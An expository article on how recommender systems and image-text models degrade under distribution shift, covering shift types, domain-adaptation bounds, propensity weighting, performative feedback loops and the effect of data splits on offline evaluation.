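# How recommender and multimodal models fail when data change, and what that means for governing their data

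## How these models use data, and the ways data can change

A recommender system is software that selects the few films, products or songs each user will see from a catalogue too large to browse. Image-text models process pictures together with words, and people use them to search, sort and ask questions about photographs. Both learn from past data. Recommenders use records of what users clicked and bought, and image-text models use pictures that were published with captions. Developers then commonly test the model on part of the same data that they kept out of training. More than 70% of published recommender studies rely on tests with historical data, according to a count cited in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026).

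The users, products and pictures a model handles after its release always differ at least slightly from those in its training data. A difference between the training data and the data used in testing or after release is called a *distribution shift*. Test data are *in-distribution* if they are of the same kind as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* if they have shifted. How a shift affects a model depends on what the model learned from its training data.

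### What a recommender learns from its log

Recommenders learn from interaction logs, which record what users saw, clicked, bought or rated. Mancino and colleagues write each entry as a triple (u, i, τ), where u is a user, i is an item and τ is any other information the platform recorded about the event, such as the time and the type of action. A rating is an explicit signal of preference, while clicks and purchases are implicit signals, which are far more plentiful but harder to interpret because people click by accident and buy gifts. A missing entry is even less informative, since a user who never watched a film may dislike it or may never have come across it.

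*Collaborative filtering* fills in those blanks using other users' ratings. The term became popular with Tapestry, an email filter that Xerox PARC built in 1992, as Castells and Jannach recount in *Recommender Systems* (2023); two years later, the GroupLens system automated the search for like-minded "neighbours". Their example is a table of five users' ratings of five items, with some ratings missing. User 1 has rated the first three items 3, 4 and 3. Three other users have rated item 4 (1, 2 and 2), and two have rated item 5 (5 and 3). A nearest-neighbour method predicts each of user 1's missing ratings by averaging the other users' ratings of that item, with more weight on users whose past ratings resemble user 1's. Whatever the weights, the predicted rating is higher for item 5, because it must fall between 3 and 5, while the prediction for item 4 must fall between 1 and 2.

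From the mid-2000s a second technique, matrix factorization, overtook this one. It gives each user a short list of numbers p_u and each item a list q_i of the same length, and scores a pair by their dot product, f(u, i) = q_i · p_u. Training adjusts the numbers until the products are close to the ratings in the table. These lists are known as *embeddings*. Nobody decides beforehand what each number stands for, but users with similar tastes end up with similar lists. Later methods keep the embeddings but train them to put items in the right order instead of predicting exact ratings. All of these methods work poorly for a new user or item, whose row or column in the table is empty, which is known as the cold-start problem.

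A plain table of ratings also ignores order, which matters because people buy a case after a phone more often than the reverse. Sequential models therefore arrange each user's entries by time and learn to predict the next item. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) describes their development from GRU4Rec, the first of them to use a recurrent neural network, to models that borrow the attention mechanism of language models. The best known of these is SASRec, from *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (2018), which processes a user's whole sequence at once and gives more weight to the earlier items that bear on the next choice. These models still store one embedding per item. To make a recommendation, they search for the item embedding that best fits the user's sequence.

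*Generative recommenders* generate an item's name instead of searching for the item, as a language model generates a word. The name is a code made of tokens, the discrete units the model handles. *LLM Biases* (2026) distinguishes two schemes by the code's length, L. When L = 1, each item has its own token, and when L > 1, each item has a sequence of tokens called a *semantic ID*. Rajput and colleagues, who introduced semantic IDs for generative recommendation, build one as follows.

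1. A ready-made text encoder turns the item's title, price, brand and category into a list of 768 numbers, and a second network compresses the list to 32.
2. A codebook holds 256 reference lists. The method picks the closest one, notes its index and subtracts it, which leaves a remainder.
3. It matches the remainder against a second codebook, and what is left after that against a third. The three indices form a code such as (7, 1, 4).
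4. A fourth number separates items that share the first three.

Items with similar descriptions thus get codes that start with the same tokens. For example, (10, 21, 35) is closer to (10, 21, 40) than to (10, 23, 32). A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, then takes the codes of a user's past items as input and generates the next code one token at a time. The probability of an item is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the user's history and the tokens before it. The model uses a vocabulary of 1,024 item tokens (four positions with 256 values each) instead of a separate embedding for every product.

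This design can help when data change because a new product gets a meaningful code from its description before anyone has bought it. Rajput and colleagues found that it improved retrieval of items with no history, and *A Survey on Sequential Recommendation* (2024) lists recommending unpopular items among the strengths of generative models. However, the codebooks come from the catalogue as it stood at training time, so they can also become outdated. *PIT* (2026), which proposes learning the codes and the recommender together, cites OneRec as a system that uses semantic IDs on a large commercial platform.

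### Models that join images and text

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms, drawn mostly from words and phrases common in the English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term. Because of this selection, the images are not a random sample of the world's pictures.

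CLIP learns by matching images with their texts. One network turns each image into an embedding, and another does the same for each text. From a batch of N pairs, the model must find the N true pairings among the N × N possible ones. Each training step raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, each with over a billion possible pairings. The trained model can then classify images into categories it was not trained on. The user writes the category names as text, and CLIP picks the name whose embedding is closest to the image's. CLIP equalled the accuracy of an established image classifier, the original ResNet-50, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that classifier was trained on. Radford and colleagues also found CLIP much more robust to natural distribution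 shifts, such as a move from photographs to sketches, than ImageNet classifiers of equal accuracy. Researchers call this advantage *effective robustness* and measure it as the accuracy on shifted data above what a model's accuracy on ordinary data would predict.

A *vision-language model* generates text, whereas CLIP can only rank texts that somebody supplies. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes such a model as having a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. The encoder typically divides the image into small squares, for instance of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into an embedding that the language model can process alongside the words of a question. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the image, the question and the answer so far. Training uses at least two sets of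 data, one of images with text and one of text alone, and either can go out of date.

Multimodal recommenders combine the two families by using product photographs and descriptions alongside the interaction log. Mancino and colleagues call these additions *multimodal side information*. A product description counts as side information because it exists whether or not anyone buys the product. A review is also text, but it belongs to the log because it arises from one user's dealings with one item. The distinction matters because a review written after a purchase can help predict that purchase only if future information leaks into the training data. Side information also adds a second source of unfamiliar data, since sellers may change the style of their photographs even when shoppers behave as before.

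### Scoring a list

For a model that gives one answer per question, accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. A recommender returns a list, so researchers need measures that account for its length and order. Recall@k is the share of a user's relevant items that appear in the top k recommendations. In an offline test, the relevant items are those the user went on to choose in the held-out data. If a user chose four items and three of them are in the top ten, Recall@10 is 0.75.

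NDCG@k (normalized discounted cumulative gain) also gives relevant items more credit the higher they rank in the list. In its simplest form, a relevant item at position r earns 1/log₂(r + 1) points. The score is the sum of these points over the first k positions, divided by the largest sum that any ordering could reach, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If there is only one relevant item, the largest possible sum is 1/log₂(2) = 1, so the item scores 1 in first place, 1/log₂(4) = 0.5 in third and about 0.29 in tenth. Recall@10 is 1 in all three cases, so a model's NDCG can fall sharply while its recall stays the same.

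### Three forms of distribution shift

In this section, x is what the model receives and y is what it should produce. For a recommender, x is a user's history and y is the item the user chooses next. For an image-text model, x is a picture and y is the right label or caption. The training data follow a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of x and y. Distribution shift means that this joint distribution differs between training and use. *CIRR* (2025) defines shift for recommenders in the same way, as a difference in the joint distribution of histories and target items between time periods or user segments.

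Since p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), the joint distribution can change through either factor. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how neural networks handle change over time, defines the standard terms. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change while p(y | x), the right output for a given input, stays fixed. For example, a music service that opens to students will see more listening histories of kinds that used to be rare, but the right next song for a given history stays the same. Covariate shift also occurs when an image-text model trained on sharp daylight photographs receives dim ones, since the correct label for a bicycle is the same in either light.

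*Label shift* is a change in p(y), the frequency of the outputs. Many definitions add that p(x | y) stays fixed, so that each class looks as it did before. For example, toys make up more of a shop's sales in December, but toy buyers may have much the same histories as they did in June. Label shift also affects a model that sorts photographs for an animal shelter when cats become a larger share of the animals the shelter takes in.

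*Concept shift*, or concept drift, is a change in p(y | x), so the same input now calls for a different output. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, give the example of the Covid-19 lockdowns, when demand for medical, fitness and entertainment products rose together. A recommender that learned from those months might offer medical supplies to anyone who buys dumbbells, and those recommendations would stop making sense once the lockdowns ended. In image data, a photograph of a phone may have the caption "the newest iPhone", which becomes false within about a year although the picture stays the same. Concept shift is the most awkward form for anyone who keeps old data because it makes some of the old examples wrong, whereas covariate shift leaves them correct but in the wrong proportions.

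Even the mildest of these changes can move a score substantially. Suppose a recommender puts a wanted item in its list 40% of the time for users in group A and 10% of the time for those in group B. If 90% of users belong to group A, the overall hit rate is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%. If the groups become equal in size, it falls to 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. This is a case of covariate shift, because the mix of users has changed while the model and its quality for each user have stayed the same.

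A change in the mix of users can also hide a drop in performance. Suppose the mix moves the other way, from 50/50 to 90/10, while the hit rate falls from 40% to 30% for group A and stays at 10% for group B. The overall hit rate rises from 25% to 28%, even though the recommender has become less accurate for group A, which is now most of the users.

Ovaisi, Heinecke and colleagues (2022) tested the first calculation on real data in *RGRecSys*, a toolkit for testing recommenders. They used a public set of 100,000 film ratings by 943 users, in which men made up 74% of the training distribution and women 26%, and resampled the test data to an even split. Every model they tried scored lower. When they tested the two groups separately, the models did much worse for women, as expected from the arithmetic. They warn that a few trials on one dataset cannot support strong conclusions, and the experiment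 is better read as an illustration than as an estimate of how large such losses usually are.

### Time, popularity and exposure

Research on recommenders more often sorts shifts by their cause. *Temporal shift* is a change in users, items or behaviour between the training period and a later one. It can involve all three forms at once, as new users arrive, seasons alter what sells and tastes change. The change need not be large. *ELBO_TDS* (2025) found that the data of a large production system fluctuated constantly, but mostly within bounds.

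*Popularity shift* is a change in how interactions are spread over popular and unpopular items. It is similar to label shift because it concerns how often each item is the right answer. A model that has learned to recommend bestsellers scores well when they dominate the test data and worse when they don't.

*Exposure shift* is the difference between the items an earlier system showed and the items a new system may show. It arises because users can only click on what they see. The probability that the log records a click on an item is the probability that the system showed the item, multiplied by the probability that the user clicks on it once it is shown. Suppose a shop shows a kettle to 800 visitors, of whom 10% click, and a teapot to 50 visitors, of whom 20% click. The log will contain 80 clicks for the kettle and 10 for the teapot, even though visitors who saw the teapot were twice as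 likely to click. A model that learns from the clicks alone will favour the kettle, and its recommendations will fill the next log, which starts a feedback loop.

To test for these shifts, researchers have to build datasets that contain them, and these datasets can differ considerably from the shifts as defined. Zhao and colleagues simulate popularity shift with a test set that balances popular and unpopular items evenly, and temporal shift by holding back the latest 20% of each user's interactions. Exposure shift is harder to test because a proper test would need users' reactions to every item, and such data are scarce. They fill in the missing ratings with predictions from a matrix factorization model. A good score on that test therefore shows agreement with another model's predictions, which is weaker evidence than agreement with users.

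### Lower accuracy and unstable output

When data change, a model can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can lose accuracy, which means its outputs are right less often on the new data than on the old. It can also show *instability*, which means its outputs change after a small change in the log it learned from or the input it receives.

*Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) formally defines stability under changes to training data. The definition compares two models on the same held-out data, one trained on a clean log and the other on the same log with some entries edited, added or removed. The system counts as robust if the two scores differ by no more than a set tolerance, for all changes up to a set size. The changes may be attacks, such as fake users who promote a product, or ordinary noise, such as accidental clicks.

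This definition compares scores, which can stay the same even when the recommendations change. Suppose one model finds a wanted item for 37 out of 100 users, and a second model does so for 37 others. The hit rate is identical, but the result has reversed for 74 users. Detecting this requires comparing the two sets of lists directly, for example by measuring the share of items they have in common. The two-group example shows the opposite case, in which the overall score fell by 12 points even though every user would get the same list as before.

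Accuracy and instability are also separate measures for image-text models. Measuring accuracy on unfamiliar pictures requires someone to know the right answers. A tester can measure instability without an answer key by rewording a question or cropping a picture slightly and counting how often the model's answer changes. However, a model that repeats the same mistake each time will look stable on this test.

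## What theory can and cannot guarantee

Learning theory can put an upper limit on how much accuracy a model loses when the data change, or offer ways to correct for the loss, if the change is of a certain kind. But before releasing a model, a developer can rarely tell from the training data alone whether the change will be of that kind.

### A limit on the error after a shift

The best-known limit comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to models that sort inputs into two classes. The *source* is the distribution that supplied the labelled training data, and the *target* is the distribution the model meets in use. If ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of wrong answers that a model h gives on each, then

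ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

An ordinary test measures the source error ε_S(h). The divergence d(S, T) compares the source and target inputs using pairs of models of the type the developer is using. Each pair disagrees on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares for any pair. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model of that type can reach. If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

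To prove the bound, let h* be the model whose source and target errors add up to λ. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target can exceed their rate on the source by at most ½ d(S, T). On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½ d(S, T) plus λ.

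A developer can estimate the divergence without task labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. The developer cannot estimate λ this way, because it includes the error of h* on the target, and measuring that error requires task labels for target inputs.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how badly misleading it can be to make source and target data look alike. Source inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, and target inputs are numbers between 1 and 2. The correct label is 1 for anything between −½ and 1½, and 0 otherwise, so a single rule classifies both sets perfectly. Suppose a developer aligns the two sets by adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input. Both sets now fill the range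 from 0 to 1, and the divergence between them is zero. But the source label is 1 in the upper half of the range, while the target label is 1 in the lower half. At each point, any classifier is therefore right on one set and wrong on the other, so its source and target error rates add up to 100%. The adjustment raised λ from 0 to 1, and checking the unlabelled data would not have revealed the change.

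The limit can also be too loose to use. With finite samples, Ben-David and colleagues add a margin that grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the models are. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.68, or 68 percentage points of error. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions. Recommenders also rank items instead of sorting them into two classes, so the result is more useful for explaining how they can fail than for calculating limits on their error.

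### Reweighting old data

*Importance weighting* estimates a model's score on target data from source data. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but p(y | x) does not. The ratio between the target and source joint distributions then depends only on the input, so the target score can be estimated by weighting each source example by w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x).

In the earlier example, a recommender had a hit rate of 40% for group A and 10% for group B, and the mix of users moved from 90/10 to 50/50. Dividing each group's new share by its old share gives a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for each user in group A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for each user in group B. A log of 1,000 users contains 900 from group A with 360 hits and 100 from group B with 10 hits. The weighted hit rate is (360 × 0.56 + 10 × 5) / 1,000 ≈ 25%, which is correct for the new mix. But weighting makes the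 estimate noisier, because one lucky hit in group B now moves it by half a percentage point, nine times as much as a hit in group A.

If the old log had no users from group B, the weight would be 0.5/0, and their hit rate could not be estimated from the log. The method also fails under concept shift, but less visibly. If group B's tastes change and its hit rate drops to 5%, the true overall rate is 22.5%, but the weighted estimate stays at 25%.

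Under temporal shift, the target data lie in the future, so developers have no inputs from which to compute weights and instead decide how much each past period should count. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) shows that three common practices are each optimal under a different assumption. Pooling all past data is best when the noise from small samples outweighs the change between periods. When change dominates, the best choice depends on how one period's random disturbances carry over to the next. One pattern favours the latest data, and another favours weights that decay exponentially with age. The analysis covers only the random changes left after accounting for trends and seasons.

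Recommenders use a version of importance weighting called *inverse propensity scoring*, which corrects for exposure shift. The propensity P(u, i) is the probability that the log contains user u's response to item i. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, estimate a recommender's average error over U users and I items as

(1 / (U · I)) × the sum of error(u, i) / P(u, i) over all logged pairs.

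A pair with a propensity of 0.05 has a one in twenty chance of entering the log and gets a weight of 20 when it does, so on average it counts once, as it should.

The same correction works for the shop that showed a kettle to 800 visitors and a teapot to 50. If the shop had 1,000 visitors and chose at random who would see each product, the propensities were 0.8 and 0.05. The kettle's 80 clicks become 80/0.8 = 100, and the teapot's 10 clicks become 10/0.05 = 200. The corrected counts recover the two-to-one preference for the teapot, which was reversed in the raw log.

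If the shop also sells a milk jug that it never showed to anyone, the jug's propensity is 0 and the log contains no response to it. The formula adds up only logged pairs, so it still produces an estimate, but the estimate includes no clicks for the jug, whether 1% or 50% of visitors would have wanted it. Schnabel and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every pair has some chance of appearing in the log. A recommender that always shows its ten highest-scoring items breaks this assumption for the rest of the catalogue.

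Where the assumption holds, the correction can change which of two sets of predictions looks better. Schnabel and colleagues used a partly synthetic set of film ratings in which they knew every rating, and revealed about 5% of them. The chance of revealing a rating depended on its value, so that the visible ratings had the same mix of stars as the original data. They then scored two flawed sets of predictions. The first predicted five stars for some one-star films, and the second predicted five stars for some four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. A plain average over the visible ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better. Inverse propensity scoring gave the right figures on average.

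The researchers in that experiment knew the propensities because they had set them. On a real platform, users also choose what to watch and rate, so the propensities must be estimated, and the correction is only as good as the estimates. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) listed how to obtain and check propensities as an open problem.

### Planning for changes nobody has seen

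Importance weighting requires a known target. *Distributionally robust optimisation* replaces it with a set of possible targets and trains for the worst of them:

choose θ to minimise the largest value of E_Q[loss(θ)] over all distributions Q within distance r of the training distribution.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, E_Q is the average under Q, and the developer picks both the distance measure and the radius r. Suppose the set contains every mix of groups A and B from 90/10 to 50/50. The existing recommender's worst hit rate is 25%, at 50/50. An alternative with hit rates of 32% for group A and 24% for group B has a worst case of 28%, so the robust method selects it. If the mix stays at 90/10, however, protecting against a shift that never happens lowers the overall hit rate from 37% to 31.2%.

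The guarantee covers only the distributions in the set. If the developer considers only changes in the mix of users, but users' tastes change instead, the real hit rate can fall below the calculated worst case. A larger set covers more possibilities but tends to produce a more cautious model, and the developer cannot determine from the training data how large the set should be.

*Invariant learning* looks for relations that hold across several *environments*, such as different periods, countries or platforms, and discards the others. Formally, it seeks a summary φ(x) of the input for which p(y | φ(x)) is the same in every environment. In the lockdown example, buying dumbbells predicts buying medical supplies in 2020 but not in 2019, so a model trained on both years should drop that link, but it could keep the link between dumbbells and exercise mats if that held in both years. The method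 works only if the relations that will later break already differ between the training environments. With a log from 2020 alone, there would be no reason to distrust the link to medical supplies. The relations that the model keeps must also continue to hold.

Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, apply a related idea to a single log. An item's embedding can absorb facts about the kind of user to whom the old system showed the item, and these facts stop being useful when the system changes. They therefore train the embedding to maximise

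I(g(T); Y | Z) − λ · I(g(T); Z),

where T is the item, g(T) its embedding, Y the user's response and Z what the platform knows about the user. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and λ here is just a penalty weight. The formula rewards an embedding for predicting the response once the user is known and penalises it for revealing who the user is. They proved that it favours the features that cause the response, on the assumption that the data include everything that influenced both what the old system showed and how users reacted. If the old system relied on a signal that the log omits, the proof no longer applies.

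### When the model changes its own data

So far the data have changed for reasons outside the model. In a feedback loop, the model itself changes them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe such a loop with a function D(θ), the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining then means fitting a new model to the data produced under the previous one:

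θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ_t).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ, and the same example works for purchases. Suppose that without the model's influence, shoppers of one type buy a product with probability 0.7 and shoppers of another type with probability 0.3. The model predicts 0.5 + θ for the first type and 0.5 − θ for the second. Its predictions also affect what shoppers see, which changes the true probabilities to 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ.

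Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25. The model then predicts 0.75 for the first type, and 75% of them do buy. Its average squared error is 0.1875. A model with θ = 1/3 has a lower error, about 0.183, but retraining never reaches it. That model predicts 0.83 where the true figure is 0.77. It exaggerates the difference between the two types, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. The loss measures only prediction, so the lower error doesn't show whether shoppers would be better off.

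Retraining may also never settle. For example, suppose a model forecasts the probability that a road will be congested. If the forecast is below ½, all the drivers come and the road jams; otherwise they stay away and it is clear. Each retrained model learns from the last result and predicts the opposite of what happens next, so the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges when ρ = Lβ/γ is below 1. L limits how much the data can move for a given change in the model, β limits how sharply the training signal responds to the data, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge.

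Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that these conditions are often false in practice. Any fixed cut-off, such as a doctor's rule to treat all patients above a certain risk score, breaks them. A list of ten recommendations has a cut-off too, because a tiny change in score can move an item from eleventh place, where nobody sees it, to tenth. Farina and Perdomo proved that a developer can still reach stability, however predictions affect the data, by switching at random between several models. The proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks generally lack. The number of models the developer must deploy also grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and a large platform might release only a few dozen models a year.

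Stability is weak evidence of a model's quality. A later overview with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them. If a platform's accuracy holds steady across retrainings, its model may be good, or its users may have adapted to a mediocre one.

Feedback can also affect individual users and the whole market differently. In the simulated online shop of *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), recommendations broadened the range of products individuals bought, mostly among medium and heavy buyers. But under most of the recommenders tested, total demand became more concentrated on a few items. Such a loop creates popularity shift even if individual purchase histories appear more varied.

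### Changes in what users want

The function D(θ) covers every effect of a model on its data, including changes in the users themselves. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) focuses on these changes in users. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so a system that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to move users towards them, and the result looks like a success when measured by ordinary engagement scores.

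A test on simulated users, whose preferences could be observed directly, compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise it over time. The long-term system scored higher on engagement, 7.49 against 5.71. When the same choices were scored by users' initial preferences, the order reversed, with −0.08 for the long-term system and 1.99 for the other. Scoring by the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations gave a similar result. When both of these preference scores were added to the training objective, the long-term system's engagement fell to 5.28, but its score on initial preferences rose to 6.21.

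When a retrained model fits its users better, it may have learned their tastes or changed them. More retraining cannot show which happened, because the log looks the same either way. Separating the two requires a baseline, and choosing one is partly a value judgement, since people's tastes also change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues' simulation does not show how large the effect is on real platforms, because they designed it so that manipulation would be advantageous and assumed a known rule for how users choose among the items on offer.

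### A limit for vision-language models

The two-class result of Ben-David and colleagues does not fit a model that answers questions about pictures in free text. Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, derived a limit for this case. They start from the mutual information between a query, made up of an image and a text, and the model's answer. This is high when different queries get suitably different answers. It also depends on the subject, since answers about medical scans draw on fewer words than answers about holiday photographs. They therefore subtract the mutual information between the same queries and reference answers:

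effective mutual information = I(query; model's answer) − I(query; reference answer).

The drop in this quantity between ordinary and shifted data is at most

H · (√D_image + √D_text) + 8 · Δ^(1/4).

D_image and D_text are the Jensen–Shannon divergences, a standard measure of distance between distributions, for the images and the texts. Visual and textual shift are separate terms that are added together, and if only the images change, the text term is zero. H reflects how varied the answers can be, and Δ measures how far the model's answers as a whole differ from the reference answers on both datasets.

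This version assumes that neither the relation between images and texts nor the right answer to each query changes. It therefore excludes concept shift, such as the outdated iPhone caption. A more general version adds terms for such changes, but Oh and colleagues tested only the simpler one.

The experiments used four models from the open LLaVA family, which are now several generations old, and 61 shifts. Of these, 34 were artificial and combined blurred or frosted images with misspelt or altered questions. The other 27 were natural and combined less familiar images with translations into six languages. Effective mutual information correlated with how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answer to the reference, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.79. The estimated limit correlated with the actual drop at 0.75 for artificial shifts and 0.57 for natural ones.

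These correlations show that the formula can help rank shifts by how much damage they are likely to do, but not that it gives a useful upper limit in a particular case. Even a small mismatch of Δ = 0.01 adds 8 × 0.01^(1/4) ≈ 2.5 to the limit, before counting any shift in images or text. Calculating Δ also requires reference answers from the new data, much as λ requires target labels. Oh and colleagues still found a moderate correlation without the Δ term, but the remaining formula is no longer an upper limit.

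### What follows for a regulator

Better mathematics will not remove the need for assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines three: that source and target inputs are similar, that some model does well on both, and that the right answer to each input stays the same. If either of the first two fails, the other two cannot guarantee success for any method without labelled target data. The paper also gives pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting the training data greatly improves the model in one task and badly damages it in the other. An auditor with full access to the training data and to unlabelled inputs from deployment could not tell which task the developer faced.

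Collecting more data helps only up to a point. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed to adapt a model to changed data can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, although most of these examples can be unlabelled.

Any guarantee of accuracy after release therefore depends on an assumption about how the data will change. A regulator who receives such a guarantee can ask the developer to state the assumption and collect data that could prove it wrong. For λ, that data is a fresh, correctly labelled sample from actual use, and for inverse propensity scoring, it is a record of how likely the system was to show each item, including those it never showed. The developer would have to repeat these checks, because a sample labelled in July cannot show whether the assumption still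 holds in December.

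## Testing recommenders on past data

Theory doesn't establish how large the loss is, so researchers try to measure it, mostly with old logs of user activity. They hide part of a log, train a model on the rest and check how high it ranks the hidden items. The test is cheap to run and needs no live users, and other researchers can repeat it on the same log.

A recommender's test score depends on which part of the log researchers hide. Mancino and colleagues reviewed 517 papers published between 2001 and 2024, with 1,497 pairings of a paper and a dataset. In 57% of the pairings, researchers hid interactions at random, regardless of date. A model tested this way may train on a user's December purchases and then be scored on predicting what the same user bought the previous June. In another 14.5%, researchers hid each user's latest interaction, and in 12.3% they hid a longer recent stretch, either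 of the whole log or of each user's history.

### One log, two splits

*Leave-one-out* hides each user's last interaction for the final test. Researchers usually also set aside the second-to-last as validation data for choosing the model's settings. A *global temporal split* trains the model on interactions before a single date, the same for all users, and tests it on later ones.

The difference shows up in a small log from a camping shop with three customers, who bought the items in the order given.

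| Customer | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | tent, stove, lamp | | | |
| Ben | | tent, stove, lamp | | boots, rope |
| Cleo | | stove | rope, lamp, boots | tent |

Leaving validation aside, leave-one-out hides Ana's lamp, Ben's rope and Cleo's tent. To predict that Ana will buy a lamp in March, the model can use what it learned from Ben, who bought a lamp after a tent and a stove, but did so months after Ana. Ana was the shop's first customer to buy a lamp, so a recommender trained in March would have had no lamp purchases to learn from. The model also ranks the rope and the boots as candidates for Ana's March list, although nobody bought either before July. This is *temporal leakage*, in which the training data contain information that would not yet have existed at the time of the prediction.

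A global temporal split at the end of September uses the first three columns for training and the fourth for testing, so nothing from the test period enters the training data. The drawback is that Ana drops out of the test, because she bought nothing after September.

Sun (2025), in *Are We Solving a Well-Defined Problem?*, adds a missing condition to the definition of the recommendation task. A recommendation for a user at time t may use only interactions recorded by time t, by any user, and only items available by then. Leave-one-out testing keeps each user's history in order but breaks this rule by letting the model train on other users' later interactions. Even the simplest baseline, a list of bestsellers, often breaks it by counting sales over the whole training log, whereas a real shop would count sales from the last week or month.

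Leakage also hides temporal shift. If tastes change in the summer, a leave-one-out split can put summer purchases in both the training and test data, so the model is never tested on a period it has not seen. *SplitLight* (Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for inspecting datasets and splits, examines Diginetica, a record of about five months of online shopping sessions. Under leave-one-out, the training and test periods overlapped completely, and 89% of the test targets showed leakage. This percentage does not measure how much the leakage raised the score.

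They also trained SASRec under both kinds of split. On MovieLens-1M, a set of a million film ratings from 2000 to 2003, NDCG@10 was 0.186 with leave-one-out and 0.091 with a global temporal split. On Amazon beauty products it was 0.057 and 0.035, while on the fashion dataset Dressipi it barely differed (0.132 and 0.134). The two splits also test different users and leave different amounts of training data, and the experiment does not separate these effects from the leak, so the gaps can't be read as the effect of temporal shift.

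### Does the split change which model wins?

*Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest comparison. It covers 75 papers on sequential recommenders, all with offline tests, from three conferences between 2022 and 2024. Of these papers, 77.3% used leave-one-out splits, 16% used a global temporal split without adapting it to next-item prediction, and only 6.7% used one adapted to that task.

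Adapting it means deciding what to predict, since a user such as Ben may have several purchases after the cutoff. Gusak and colleagues compared five options against leave-one-out on eight datasets: two of film ratings, three of product and beer reviews, two of clicks in online shops and one from a music service. They set the cutoff after the first 90% of interactions. As their reference, they used the *successive* option, in which the model predicts each later item in turn and that item is added to the user's history before the next prediction. This option comes closest to a live service, where histories grow with every click but models are retrained less often.

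They trained roughly a hundred versions each of SASRec, GRU4Rec and BERT4Rec, a model that learns by filling in masked items. They then ranked the versions by NDCG@10 under each test and measured how well the rankings agreed with the reference.

| Test | What the model must predict for Ben | Kendall correlation with the successive test |
|---|---|---|
| Successive | boots, then rope | reference |
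| Random | boots or rope, drawn by lot | 0.91 |
| Last | rope | 0.83 |
| Leave-one-out | rope, with no common cutoff for training data | 0.71 |
| First | boots | 0.62 |
| All | boots and rope together, from his history up to September | 0.43 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.71 means that two tests rank about 85% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. At 0.91, the share is about 95%.

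The *first* option does badly because the cutoff tends to fall between a user's visits, so the first item afterwards opens a new session. On the music service, the median gap before that item was four days, compared with 14 seconds between interactions overall. The *all* option is a different task because the model has to predict a long stretch of behaviour without seeing any of it.

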